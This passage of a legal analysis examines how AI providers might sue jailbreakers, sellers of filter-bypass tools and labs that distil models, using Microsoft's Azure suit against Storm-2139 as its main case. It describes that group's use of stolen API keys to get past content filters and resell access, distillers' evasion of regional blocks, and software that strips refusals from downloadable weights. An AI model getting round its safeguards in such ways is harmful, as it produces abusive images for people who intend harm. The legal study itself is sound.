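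For computer programs, the EU's 2009 Software Directive applies to people who distribute a tool, or possess one for commercial purposes, if the tool's "sole intended purpose" is to help others remove or circumvent a device protecting a program. It does not ban the act of circumvention itself. A seller could avoid liability by showing that the tool had another real purpose, such as testing a model's safeguards. The directive also lets a lawful user observe and test how a program works, and a contract cannot take that right away.

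The same court weakened the software theory further in *Sony v. Datel* (2024). Datel sold add-ons that let PlayStation players cheat by changing values that a running game had stored in the console's memory. The court held that the Software Directive did not protect those values, because changing them did not reproduce the program. The case concerned infringement rather than circumvention, but a jailbreak similarly changes what a program receives and produces without changing its code.

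EU law also has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment to assemble, and the Copyright Directive protects digital locks on those too. That might help a European company whose chatbot answers from its own database, but an American provider generally can't claim the right. Britain kept similar anti-circumvention rules and may also recognize copyright in computer-generated works. A chatbot's output could then be the protected work that is missing in the US, though it would not exist until the jailbreak had succeeded.

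### The distiller and the evader

The distiller's methods probably count as circumvention. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that disguising browsers, rotating IP addresses and solving tests meant for humans could qualify, and hiding a lab's location to get past a regional block is similar. But the lab collects mostly uncopyrighted text, which should defeat the claim under her ruling. The provider could instead point to the copyrighted design of its website, as Ticketmaster did successfully in 2007 against a company whose software bought tickets automatically. However, a lab never sees the website if it uses the API, and the pages it would see there are usually open to any free user.

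Section 1201 fits better than the CFAA when a user knowingly bypasses a safety filter, because it does not depend on whether he had permission to enter the computer. But nobody owns the answer he obtains, so the provider would have to persuade a court that the jailbreak gave him access to its software. A customer who jailbreaks a model to read its system prompt faces a more serious claim, although he may be much less dangerous.

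### Sellers of bypass tools

The ban on circumvention tools would be more useful for safety than the ban on circumvention itself, if a provider could show that its filters protect a copyrighted work. A provider may never identify most of the people who jailbreak its model, and it would recover little from each. A seller who supplies thousands of these users has to advertise, take payments and keep the tool working as the provider changes its filters. An injunction against that seller could prevent far more misuse than a judgment against any one customer. The provider could also sue the seller before it knew whether a particular customer had made a sexual image or a weapon.

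Section 1201 covers a tool or service if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for circumvention. A website that advertises an "unfiltered" version of a commercial model could meet the last test. Gonzalez Rogers held that providing a circumvention service is enough, so the seller need not charge for it. In the Reddit case, the judge let separate claims proceed against SerpApi for supplying the tool and against Perplexity for using it. A transfer station that gets banned customers past a provider's checks would be in SerpApi's position. Microsoft included a section 1201 claim when it sued a group that sold ways around its image generator's safeguards.

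Some bypass tools are only text. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that a magazine remove a DVD decryption program it had posted. The court accepted that computer code is speech but reasoned that the law targeted what the code did. A jailbreak prompt also makes a computer do something, but it is written in ordinary English, and a person can read it as an explanation of how a model fails. Someone who publishes a jailbreak prompt in an article would have a stronger free speech defence than someone who sells a program that sends it automatically. Section 1201 also has exceptions for some security testing and encryption research.

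The ban on circumvention tools probably doesn't cover software that removes the trained refusals from a downloadable model. A person who downloads Llama already has the whole file, so the refusals don't control access to the weights, much as Lexmark's chip didn't control access to a program that its customers could read. Meta would have to rely on its licence to act against someone who sells such software.

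## Microsoft's lawsuit over bypassed safeguards

Microsoft has used section 1201 and several other laws against people who sold a way around a model's safeguards. On December 19, 2024, it sued ten unnamed defendants in a Virginia federal court over abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. The suit is probably the fullest attempt so far to use these laws to stop harmful outputs.

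### Stolen keys and a resold service

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images its rules forbid. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the keys came from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and Microsoft did not know exactly how the thieves got all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* adds that the group collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources.

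The group allegedly used the keys to enter the service, got past its content filters, and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content. This led to thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft kept the images, the prompts and the celebrities' names out of its court filings to avoid spreading the material further.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. The business resembled a transfer station, except that it used real companies' accounts, leaving those companies to pay for the images, while a typical station registers its own.

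Microsoft's amended complaint, submitted on February 27, 2025, names Arian Yadegarnia of Iran and three other people, who appear to live in Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft also declined to name someone in Florida.

Seven of the remaining defendants were users. Microsoft accused four of them of making sexual images of celebrities. The other three had apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's terms, and the company sued them only for gaining unauthorized access.

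### The seven claims

Microsoft wrote that it was suing to protect "itself, its customers, and the public". The seven legal claims in its suit mostly protect things that belong to Microsoft or its customers.

Microsoft used the CFAA claim to protect its computers. Someone who enters with a stolen key plainly lacks permission, and Microsoft said its staff and lawyers had spent months on the problem, at a cost well above the $5,000 minimum. But it sued under a provision that requires damage as well as loss, and the statute defines damage as impairing data, a program or a system. Microsoft did not describe any impairment in that claim, and a server that produces a forbidden image may be working normally. The provision on obtaining information doesn't require damage and looks like a better fit.

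Two claims rely on section 1201, one against people who circumvented Microsoft's technical locks and the other against those who supplied the tools. Microsoft wanted to protect its own software, including the filters, which it said reflected "nuanced artistic and safety considerations". It did not claim copyright in the images. Relying on copyright in its software avoids problems with the rule that a work needs a human author, at least for code that people wrote.

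Microsoft identified two safeguards, its API key system and its content filters. The key system easily counts as an access control because, unlike the robots.txt files in the ruling that Sookman quotes, it keeps out anyone without a valid key. The defendants could still cite the New York decision that using someone else's password is not circumvention. Microsoft alleged that they also manipulated their requests, which might distinguish its case from that one.

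The defendant in Hong Kong faces only the claim over supplying tools and a racketeering claim. Microsoft's specific allegations about him concern a version of the software built for Google's cloud service, which could make it hard to show that he helped anyone bypass Microsoft's safeguards.

Microsoft's trademark claim depends on a hidden label that its service adds to each image. The label identifies the service as the source and contains Microsoft's trademark. Microsoft argued that people might think it had approved the images and that the association would harm its reputation. The defendants could reply that the label is true, since Microsoft's service did make the images. The label is also a safety feature that helps people recognise AI images, and the claim would be much weaker for any image whose label someone had removed. Even so, Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating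 an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the whole case under trademark.

The racketeering claim uses RICO, a 1970 statute aimed at organised crime. Microsoft had to allege that a group had committed a pattern of crimes, and it chose wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials. A successful plaintiff recovers three times the loss to its business or property, plus legal fees.

The last two claims come from Virginia law. Trespass to chattels protects physical property, in this case servers, from unauthorised use. Interference with contract protects Microsoft's agreements with the customers whose keys the group stole, because it allegedly drained money from their accounts.

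The celebrities would benefit from an order that stopped the group from making more images, but any damages from these claims would go to Microsoft.

### The damages Microsoft could claim

Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts of circumvention and at least 2,500 acts of supplying tools or services. Section 1203 of the Copyright Act sets statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, so each claim is worth between $500,000 and $6.25 million. The two claims together could reach $12.5 million, although a judge might refuse to award damages twice for the same event.

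Microsoft did not say whether it had counted images, requests or uses of a key. It would also have to collect any award from individuals, most of whom are apparently outside the United States.

### Why Microsoft did not sue for breach of contract

Microsoft quoted its own terms at length in the complaint. Its customer agreement forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in a product, and its code of conduct for AI services bans sexually explicit content. Both rules cover the group's alleged conduct, yet none of the seven claims is for breach of a contract with Microsoft.

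The most likely reason Microsoft did not bring a contract claim against the defendants is that it could not show they had agreed to a contract. They used keys stolen from Microsoft's customers, and the contracts covering those keys were with the customers. Microsoft's agreement also makes the customer responsible for any use that breaks the rules. A contract claim would therefore have been a better fit against the customers whose keys were stolen than against the people who stole them.

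Microsoft did include a claim for breach of contract in a 2026 New York case that did not involve an AI model. Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* describes a suit against four unidentified people accused of abusing a Microsoft service that certifies software as trustworthy. Two of them had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts. On May 22 the court granted a preliminary injunction and found that Microsoft would probably succeed on its statutory and common law claims.

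That ruling is more useful against the distiller than the Azure case is, because the distiller also opens its own accounts under false names. But it was a preliminary decision, and the defendants may not have put up any defence.

Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no model creator had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms. The Azure case is consistent with this, since Microsoft sought both without relying on its terms. OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway Medical included a contract claim, but OpenEvidence sued to keep a system prompt from a competitor. Neither case tested whether a provider can enforce a safety restriction under contract law.

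### The same claims against a paying customer

If the evader had used Azure under his own name, paid for it, and jailbroken the image generator to make a sexual picture of his neighbour, most of Microsoft's claims would fail. The CFAA and trespass claims would probably fail because he had permission to use the computers. There would be no interference claim because he did not drain another customer's account. Because he acted alone and paid for what he used, there would be no criminal group and no obvious fraud.

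The trademark claim doesn't depend on a stolen key. If he posted the picture with its label intact, Microsoft could argue that people would associate the company with the image. He would have the same answer as Storm-2139, that the label is accurate. If he kept the picture to himself, nobody else would see the label and be confused by it.

Part of the section 1201 claim would also survive. Microsoft could no longer rely on its key system, but it could still argue that he had circumvented its filters. Azure's filters suit this argument better than trained refusals would, because they are separate software. Microsoft also lets some approved customers control the filters fully, so it can argue that he lacked the authority it gives them to get past the filters. These approvals might help a little under the CFAA too, since they make the filter depend partly on who the customer is.

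Microsoft would still need to show that a paying customer who bypassed the filters gained access to a copyrighted work. It alleged that Storm-2139 reached parts of its software that the filters would have blocked, but a paying customer was already entitled to use the image generator.

Microsoft would face the same difficulty if a seller helped paying customers get past the filters. It might also have a claim that the seller had induced those customers to break their contracts. That claim would differ from the one it brought in Virginia, which was about stolen credentials and lost funds.

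Microsoft sued three users for access alone, which shows how little its main claims depend on the images. The CFAA, trespass and interference claims would have been almost unchanged if the group had used the stolen keys to make harmless pictures. Such a case is easier to prove because a court need not decide whether an image is harmful, but it offers little help against someone who makes a harmful image from a legitimate account.

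### What the suit achieved

Microsoft had already cut off much of the abuse before it sued. It said in its complaint that the group would have kept using the stolen credentials after September 2024 if Microsoft had not cancelled and replaced them, but it also alleged that the fraud continued until at least January 2025. Replacing credentials also does not stop a group from finding others or attacking a different provider.

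Microsoft filed the lawsuit under seal, and before the case became public, Judge Michael Nachmanoff authorised it to seize a website that the group relied on. Virginia was a convenient place to sue because companies there run the registries for web addresses ending in .org and .net. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the court unsealed the complaint in mid-January 2025.

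The seizure also produced evidence. Microsoft (2025) wrote in its annual security report that redirecting the group's main web address to its own servers helped it learn more about the people involved. Some members began blaming each other, and others posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails accusing particular members. The sender of one email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft did not confirm.

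Two months after suing unidentified defendants, Microsoft had identified four of them. In March 2025 it referred the case to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol.

There is less evidence of what happened to the defendants. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, records the seized domains but no judgment, arrest or conviction in this case. It does report such results in other cases. An Egyptian court sentenced members of a phishing group to two to three years in prison in February 2026, 15 months after Microsoft acted against them. Investigations into another phishing service led to arrests in Nigeria within three months. Microsoft has had reason to publicise any success against Storm-2139, so the lack of a reported result is some evidence that there hasn't been one, though investigators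 may still be working on the case.

It is also unclear how much abuse the suit prevented. Microsoft says it cut off the group's revenue but gives no figures for harmful images before and after. For an earlier case against sellers of fraudulent accounts, it reported that fake registrations fell by about 60 per cent. A comparable figure here would need to include other providers, because Microsoft had evidence that the group was targeting them too.

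If the defendants never appear in court, Microsoft could ask for a default judgment. It did so in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8* (2015), where it also sought a permanent injunction against unidentified defendants. The judge adopted a magistrate's recommendations on that request. A permanent injunction in the Azure case could help Microsoft act against replacement websites, but it would be a weak precedent on whether a safety filter is an access control, because no one would have argued the other side.

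## Reaching a defendant in another country

The people Microsoft named in its Azure suit all appear to live abroad, one of them in Iran. A judge in Virginia can order them to pay damages but has no power to collect the money in Iran. A provider suing a foreign company that distilled its model would have a much richer defendant but the same difficulty collecting abroad, and its case could fail long before that stage.

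### Finding the lab and the evidence

A provider can sue defendants it hasn't identified and, with the judge's permission, subpoena American email hosts, payment processors and cloud companies that may know who they are. This works less well against a lab that used a transfer station, because the accounts, cards and email addresses belong to the station's operator or to people the operator paid.

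The evidence of what the lab did with the outputs is probably in China. China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids anyone there to give a foreign court data stored in the country without official approval. American judges often order companies to produce such records anyway. If the lab refuses, the judge can let the jury assume the records would have hurt the lab's case. That may help the provider win, but the provider would still be guessing how much of the rival model came from its outputs.

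### Jurisdiction and Rule 4(k)(2)

A US court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the particular defendant. The defendant must usually have directed its conduct at the place where the court sits, and the claim must relate to that conduct. It isn't enough that the plaintiff is based there.

A foreign lab may have strong links to the United States as a whole but only weak links to any one state. Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court consider all of those links together if the claim arises under federal law, no state's courts would have jurisdiction over the defendant, and exercising jurisdiction is consistent with the Constitution.

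Microsoft used this rule as a fallback. It mainly argued that the Azure defendants had deliberately used computers in Virginia. They had picked .org and .net web addresses, which depend on the registries there, and had set up their system to copy images to an Amazon computer in the state. Microsoft argued that people with their technical knowledge "necessarily understood" that they were relying on the registries' Virginia hardware. The web address argument goes too far, because it would let Virginia courts hear claims over almost any .org site in the world. The Amazon computer is a better link. In *MacDermid v. Deiter* (2012), a federal appeals court let a Connecticut company sue a Canadian employee in Connecticut because she had knowingly taken files from its server there, even though she never left Canada.

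Microsoft also listed the defendants' links to the US as a whole, in case their links to Virginia weren't enough for jurisdiction. The defendants had used Microsoft's and Amazon's servers, as well as the network company Cloudflare and the two registries.

The distiller has stronger links than that. It sends millions of prompts to a company it knows is American, and may disguise its location to do so. It could reply that it never chose where the provider's servers were, and that a data centre in Ireland or Singapore may have processed the prompts. The Supreme Court somewhat weakened such objections in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), which held that the constitutional limits on federal courts differ from those on state courts. But that case concerned a statute Congress wrote for terrorism victims, and the Court didn't say how far its reasoning extends.

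Rule 4(k)(2) requires a federal claim, so a provider that sues only for breach of contract can't use it. The provider would instead rely on a forum clause, in which the customer agrees in advance to be sued in a particular court. Under Google's general API terms, for instance, that court is in Santa Clara County, California. Agreeing to such a clause counts as consent to jurisdiction, so the court doesn't need to assess the defendant's contacts with the forum.

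If the lab bought access from a transfer station and never accepted the terms, it never accepted the forum clause either. The Ninth Circuit sometimes applies a forum clause to outsiders whose conduct is closely related to the contract. That might cover a lab that directed the station operator's purchases, but probably not an ordinary customer of the station.

Consent also helps when a US judgment has to be enforced abroad, because foreign courts may not accept the American grounds for jurisdiction. English courts enforce a US judgment only if the defendant was present in the US when the case began or had submitted to the court, for example through a forum clause. If Microsoft won a US judgment against the Azure defendant who is in Britain, and jurisdiction rested only on Rule 4(k)(2), an English judge would probably refuse to enforce it.

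### Serving papers in China

The provider must formally deliver the lawsuit to the lab. China and the US both belong to the Hague Service Convention. Under it, the provider sends translated papers to China's Ministry of Justice, which arranges delivery through a local court. This can take many months. China has objected to service by post. If no proof of delivery arrives within six months despite reasonable efforts, an American judge may still enter a default judgment.

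To speed up service, the provider might serve an American subsidiary or ask the judge to allow service by email, although judges disagree about whether the Convention permits email service for defendants in China. It could also write a method of service into its terms. In *Rockefeller v. SinoType* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a Chinese company had waived formal service by agreeing to receive notices by courier. The company had not defended the arbitration, which ended in an award of more than $414 million.

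These shortcuts can make the judgment unenforceable in China. According to China Justice Observer, a legal information site, Chinese courts require that a defendant in China be served with the summons by a method China accepts. The site reported only three known cases in which Chinese courts had refused foreign judgments on public policy grounds, and in all three the foreign court had sent papers by fax or post. A provider that hopes to collect in China should therefore use the slower method that China accepts, even if an American judge would allow a shortcut.

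### How far US statutes reach

American statutes normally apply only inside the US unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The DTSA has a broad exception, and *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024) shows how large the resulting damages can be. Hytera, a radio maker based in Shenzhen, was struggling to match Motorola's digital radios. It hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, who brought it source code and thousands of confidential documents. Hytera then sold radios based on this material around the world. A jury in Chicago awarded Motorola $764.6 million. The trial judge reduced this to $543.7 million, partly because the jury had counted some of Hytera's gains twice.

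By the appeal, Hytera no longer denied the theft but argued that American law did not entitle Motorola to profits from sales abroad. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument for trade secrets because 18 U.S.C. § 1837 extends the law to foreign conduct if "an act in furtherance of the offense was committed in the United States". (The statute also covers foreign conduct by American citizens and companies.) Hytera had committed such an act by promoting its radios at American trade shows. The court borrowed its test from conspiracy law, so the American act need not itself break the law or cause any particular foreign sale. It upheld $135.8 million for Hytera's profits worldwide and $271.6 million in punitive damages.

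Scholars have disagreed about this ruling. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* called the court's reading of the DTSA "robust" and "laudable". A reply on the same site, *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024), says the reading is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's concerns about applying American law abroad. Clifner (2026) argues that the liability is out of proportion to what Hytera did in the US, and that the statute should cover foreign conduct only if the defendant acquired the secret in the US. The Supreme Court declined to hear Hytera's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Motorola Ices Win as Justices Let Trade Secret Law's Reach Stand*, 2025), so other appeals courts are still free to disagree with the ruling.

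The distiller might be liable even under Clifner's narrower rule, because a lab that extracts hidden reasoning from a server in Oregon has arguably acquired it there, whereas Hytera's engineers took the files in Malaysia. Under *Hytera*, the provider wouldn't need that argument if the lab promoted the resulting model to American customers. But section 1837 extends the reach only of trade secret claims, and most of what the distiller collects isn't secret.

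Copyright law has no such provision, and Motorola did much worse on its copyright claim. To recover foreign profits, it had to prove that Hytera first infringed its copyright inside the US. It argued that the engineers had downloaded its code from a server in Illinois. But Motorola kept identical copies on servers elsewhere, including Malaysia, and its own expert admitted there was no evidence of which server the engineers had used. The Seventh Circuit limited the copyright award to Hytera's American sales and sent it back to the trial judge, suggesting that it might fall from $136.3 million to roughly a tenth of that.

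A provider that sues under section 1201 could run into the same difficulty as Motorola. Section 1201 has no equivalent of section 1837, so the provider would want to argue that the lab bypassed a technical protection inside the US. Large providers answer requests from data centres in several countries, and they may struggle to prove this unless they record which data centre handled the lab's prompts, which costs little.

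The CFAA is easier to apply. Breaking into an American computer from abroad has an effect in the US, and in *United States v. Ivanov* (2001) a Connecticut judge allowed the prosecution of a man accused of hacking a local company from Russia. Since 2001 the definition of a protected computer has expressly included machines outside the US that affect American commerce or communications. A provider could therefore use the CFAA even if a data centre in Ireland had processed the prompts, but it would still have to prove that the access was unauthorised.

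Contract law has no fixed territorial limit. The parties can choose which law governs their agreement, and providers usually choose the law of their home state. Courts abroad generally respect that choice in contracts between businesses, except where local rules apply that a contract can't override.

### What Motorola has collected

The original judgment against Hytera came to $631.6 million with interest, costs and legal fees. The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera as Landmark Trade Secret Case* (2026) reports that Hytera had paid $232 million of it by July 4, 2026, more than nine years after Motorola sued. Hytera had also paid $61 million in royalties on later sales. It reported owing about $116 million more in royalties on its current radios, under an order it was appealing. The trial judge had still not recalculated the copyright award.

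Motorola needed repeated help from the court to get this far. According to Motorola Solutions' *Hytera Continues to Use Stolen Trade Secrets*, Hytera made its first royalty payment only after the judge held it in contempt in August 2023. The judge held Hytera in contempt again two years later because it had sold a subsidiary for €75.5 million while it owed Motorola $489 million and was under an order not to transfer assets (Foretek, 2025, *Motorola Wins Contempt Order Over Hytera Subsidiary Sale*).

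Hytera also asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its newer radios did not infringe, and kept the case secret from Motorola for a long time. When Hytera did not obey an American order to stop pursuing the case, the judge in Chicago fined it $1 million a day and barred it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world. The Seventh Circuit soon suspended those sanctions.

These orders put pressure on Hytera because it had customers and subsidiaries outside China and wanted to keep them. A lab that earns nearly all its money at home could ignore a contempt order with few consequences, though its executives might have to be careful about where they travelled.

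### US judgments in Chinese courts

The alternative is to ask a Chinese court to enforce the American judgment. The two countries have no treaty on this, so Chinese courts rely on reciprocity, which roughly means they enforce judgments from countries that would enforce theirs. They have become much more willing to recognise foreign judgments. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global* counts 32 that they recognised between 2016 and 2025, compared with two in the decade before.

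JTN (2026), a Chinese law firm, reports an official figure of 972 foreign judgments in 2025, far higher than the count of 32. The larger figure probably consists mostly of divorces, which the smaller one excludes, so it is weak evidence of a provider's chances.

Chinese courts have a mixed record on recognising American judgments. China Justice Observer's *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments* (2019), as updated in September 2024, lists 12 Chinese cases on American judgments. The courts recognised the judgment in six and refused in four. China Justice Observer's *December 2025 Update* (2025) adds another refusal. It also mentions a Beijing court that enforced a South Korean judgment about intellectual property, so foreign judgments on that subject can be enforced in China. But these cases don't show how a Chinese court would treat a large award against one of the country's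 leading AI companies.

Even if a Chinese court agreed to enforce a foreign award, it would probably reduce the amount. Guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued at the end of 2021 allows courts to refuse to enforce the part of an award that significantly exceeds the actual loss. A court in Guangzhou enforced the compensation but not the punitive damages in three American judgments over visa fraud, according to Conflict of Laws' *August 2022 Update* (2022).

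Motorola's trade secret award shows how much of a US judgment could go unenforced in China. Of the $407.4 million that the Seventh Circuit upheld, $271.6 million was punitive. The remaining $135.8 million was Hytera's profit, while the trial judge had put Motorola's lost profits at $86.2 million. A Chinese court that allowed only the actual loss would enforce about a fifth of the total. Such a court could also reduce statutory damages under section 1201 and the triple damages Microsoft could claim under RICO.

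Chinese courts can also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment outright. Under the 2023 amendment to the Civil Procedure Law, they can do so if the foreign court had no proper connection with the dispute, according to Baker McKenzie's *China New Rules for Foreign Related Litigation* (2023). A California court hearing a San Francisco company's claim over its own service should have that connection. A Chinese ruling on the same dispute is another ground for refusal, and a greater risk to the company because the lab can try to obtain one. Like Hytera, the lab could ask a Chinese court to declare that it had done nothing wrong. If it won first, the American judgment would be unenforceable in China.

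China's courts may also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that violates state sovereignty, security or the public interest. They have seldom done so, but a distillation case would be unusually political. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese expert who called Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back China's technology. ASIL, a society of international lawyers, points out that the 2021 guidance doesn't formally bind Chinese courts, which leaves them room to respond to worsening relations with the US.

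Even if a court recognises a foreign judgment, the winner may not collect any money. Huang (2024) stresses this in *How many monetary judgments that Chinese courts decided to enforce are successfully enforced?*, using the example of Kolmar, a company that persuaded a Chinese court to recognise its Singapore judgment. That decision is famous among lawyers, but it doesn't show that Kolmar was ever paid.

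### Arbitration

In arbitration, the parties choose a private tribunal instead of a court. China and the US both belong to the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards except on a short list of grounds, such as the lack of a valid agreement, inadequate notice or conflict with public policy. A Chinese court must get approval from higher courts, ultimately the Supreme People's Court, before refusing to enforce a foreign award. JTN's figures include 108 foreign awards that Chinese courts recognised and enforced in 2025.

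Providers' terms differ on whether disputes go to arbitration or to court. OpenAI's terms for individual users require arbitration for most disputes but let the company go to court for an order to stop abuse of its services. Anthropic's commercial terms in force in 2025 also provided for arbitration. Google's API terms specify a court. Providers seem to have written these clauses mainly for claims by their customers, and a clause that suits those claims may work poorly for collecting money from a lab in Beijing.

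An arbitration clause can make a court judgment unenforceable abroad. Sunvalley Solar, an American company, won a default judgment in California against a Chinese supplier, Baoding Tianwei, although their contract called for arbitration. *Silence Is Not Submission* (Yu, 2025) describes how a court in Hebei province refused to enforce the judgment because the supplier's failure to appear in California did not waive its right to arbitrate. A provider with an arbitration clause could easily make the same mistake, since a court case against a lab that never appears would look easy to win.

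If the provider arbitrates, it still has to prove that the lab agreed to the arbitration clause. The lab may deny knowing about the fake customers who clicked "I agree". A tribunal in San Francisco might find that the lab's staff posed as those customers, but a Chinese court can reconsider the question.

A provider could choose Hong Kong as the seat of arbitration for business customers. Under a 2019 arrangement, a party to an arbitration run there by an approved institution can ask mainland Chinese courts to freeze the other side's assets before the tribunal decides, a remedy American courts can't offer. Many American customers would dislike this clause, so the provider might apply it only to companies from certain regions, but its terms exclude those companies as customers.

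### Assets and business partners in the US

Collecting from the lab's US assets is usually simpler. A court can order a company that owes the lab money to pay the provider instead. If Moonshot's agreements with American companies that host Kimi K3 require payments to Moonshot, a provider with a judgment against Moonshot could try to claim those payments. This approach is less useful against DeepSeek because anyone can host its R1 model without paying for a licence. A judgment against a lab also doesn't automatically extend to an American company in the same group, because that company is a separate legal entity.

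An injunction can affect more companies than a damages award, because it also binds anyone who has notice of it and actively helps the defendant disobey it. An American cloud company that rents servers to a defendant lab for banned training runs might have to stop. The injunction would probably not bind a business that had downloaded the finished weights on its own initiative.

Resellers are an easier target than labs. The operator of a transfer station needs servers, a web address and a way to take payments, and often buys at least one of these from an American company. Microsoft cut off Storm-2139's sales by seizing a website the group relied on, without having to collect money from the people behind it. Operators can move to another address, but they lose customers each time.

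The US International Trade Commission can block imports that benefit from stolen trade secrets, and because its orders apply to goods, it does not need jurisdiction over the thief. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), an appeals court let it act against imported railway wheels even though the theft took place in China. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the same court held that the agency's power covers physical articles and not data sent over the internet. The agency therefore cannot block a model that arrives as a download, though it might be able to block a robot that contains the model.

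### Suing in Europe

If the lab sells its model in the EU, the provider could sue it there and avoid having to enforce an American judgment abroad. The EU's trade secrets directive lets a court ban "infringing goods", which include products whose functioning significantly benefits from an unlawfully obtained secret. That could help a provider whose model's hidden reasoning had been extracted, if a court accepted that a hosted model counts as goods.

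The directive is less helpful against ordinary distillation because it permits reverse engineering of publicly available products. Its preamble says that parties can agree otherwise by contract, but that national law may limit their freedom to do so. So a provider can't be sure that its ban on reverse engineering would turn a customer's experiments into a trade secret violation.

EU software law gives customers a stronger right to study what they use. World Programming, a British company, bought copies of a learning edition of software from SAS Institute of North Carolina. It studied how the software behaved, partly in ways the licence didn't allow, and wrote its own program to do the same work. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's highest court held that copyright protects neither a program's functions nor its programming language. It also confirmed that a licence can't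 take away a lawful user's right to study a program.

A distiller would say that it does much the same, since it runs a program it has paid for, studies the output and builds a competitor. The provider could answer that the right belongs to people who lawfully use a copy, whereas the distiller lied to get an account and never had a copy. It could also cite *Ryanair v. PR Aviation*, where the same court let a website's terms restrict the use of unprotected data. If a court treats distillation as studying a program, the customer's right to do it may override the contract, but if it treats distillation as reusing unprotected text, the contract probably stands. The second description seems closer, because distillers train on the answers themselves, whereas World Programming wrote its own code.

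The rest of the SAS dispute shows that American providers may be unable to enforce a US judgment abroad. SAS also sued in North Carolina, where a jury found that World Programming had broken the licence and committed fraud. The judge tripled the damages to about $79 million. In 2018 an English judge refused to enforce that judgment, partly because it conflicted with the customer's right to study software and partly because a British statute bars the enforcement of multiple damages. But in 2020 a US appeals court upheld an order that stopped World Programming from licensing its software to new American customers until it paid the damages.

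An individual in Europe who evades a usage policy would be harder to sue than a company. EU law generally lets a business sue a consumer only in the consumer's home country, even if the contract's forum clause names a court elsewhere. The provider would have to hire lawyers there to pursue a breach of contract that may bring only nominal damages, such as one dollar.

### Suing in China

A provider could also sue the lab in China, where most of its assets are, and would then not need a Chinese court to recognize a foreign judgment. However, Conflict of Laws' *China's New Civil Procedure Law and the Hague Choice of Court Convention* explains that under Article 280 of China's amended procedure law, courts may decline a case if the parties have agreed to sue only in a foreign court. If the provider's terms allow suits only in California, they could therefore prevent it from using the court best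 able to make the lab pay. The provider could avoid this by reserving the right to sue wherever the customer has assets.

Chinese trade secret law has some advantages for plaintiffs. Once the owner has shown that it protected the secret and produced reasonable evidence of a violation, the burden can shift to the defendant to disprove it. This helps because plaintiffs in China can't demand the other side's files as freely as in the US. A court can award up to five times the normal damages for malicious violations. Reverse engineering is lawful in China too, but the Supreme People's Court has said that a defendant who first obtained the secret improperly can't use reverse engineering as an excuse.

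China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as amended with effect from October 15, 2025, goes further than anything in US federal law. It forbids a business from using fraud, coercion or circumvention of technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. The data doesn't have to be secret or copyrighted. Opening thousands of false accounts looks like a plain case of fraud, but a lab that did so would argue that answers the model generates on request are not data the provider "holds". This is similar to the argument against applying *Compulife* to distillation.

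Chinese courts had already protected a model under the older version of this law. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, sued a company whose camera app copied the effect of a Douyin feature that turned pictures of people into comic-book characters. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, holding that a model's structure and parameters can be a competitive interest worth protecting, and that the rival had used Douyin's without doing the development work itself. The close match between the two models was important evidence. A provider could not prove distillation that way, because a distilled model has its own structure and different weights, but the court's objection to taking the results of a competitor's investment could still apply.

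Copyright would probably be less useful. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a picture made with Stable Diffusion could be copyrighted, and that the man who wrote the prompts owned the copyright. If another court took the same view of a chatbot's answers, the distiller would probably own the copyright in them, having written the prompts.

An American provider would also have to explain what it had lost in China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, so a lab could say it had taken no Chinese customers from them. Moonshot and Alibaba are better placed to use the law, which since the amendment also covers conduct abroad that harms competition inside China. Whoever sues, the law protects businesses and markets, so it would not help a provider enforce a ban on weapons instructions or sexual images against a user in Shanghai. That would be a matter for the Chinese police.

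## Whether a ban on distillation protects safety

Providers argue that banning distillation also protects the public. If they are right, a court might treat these bans more like safety restrictions, which are less vulnerable to preemption than competition restrictions.

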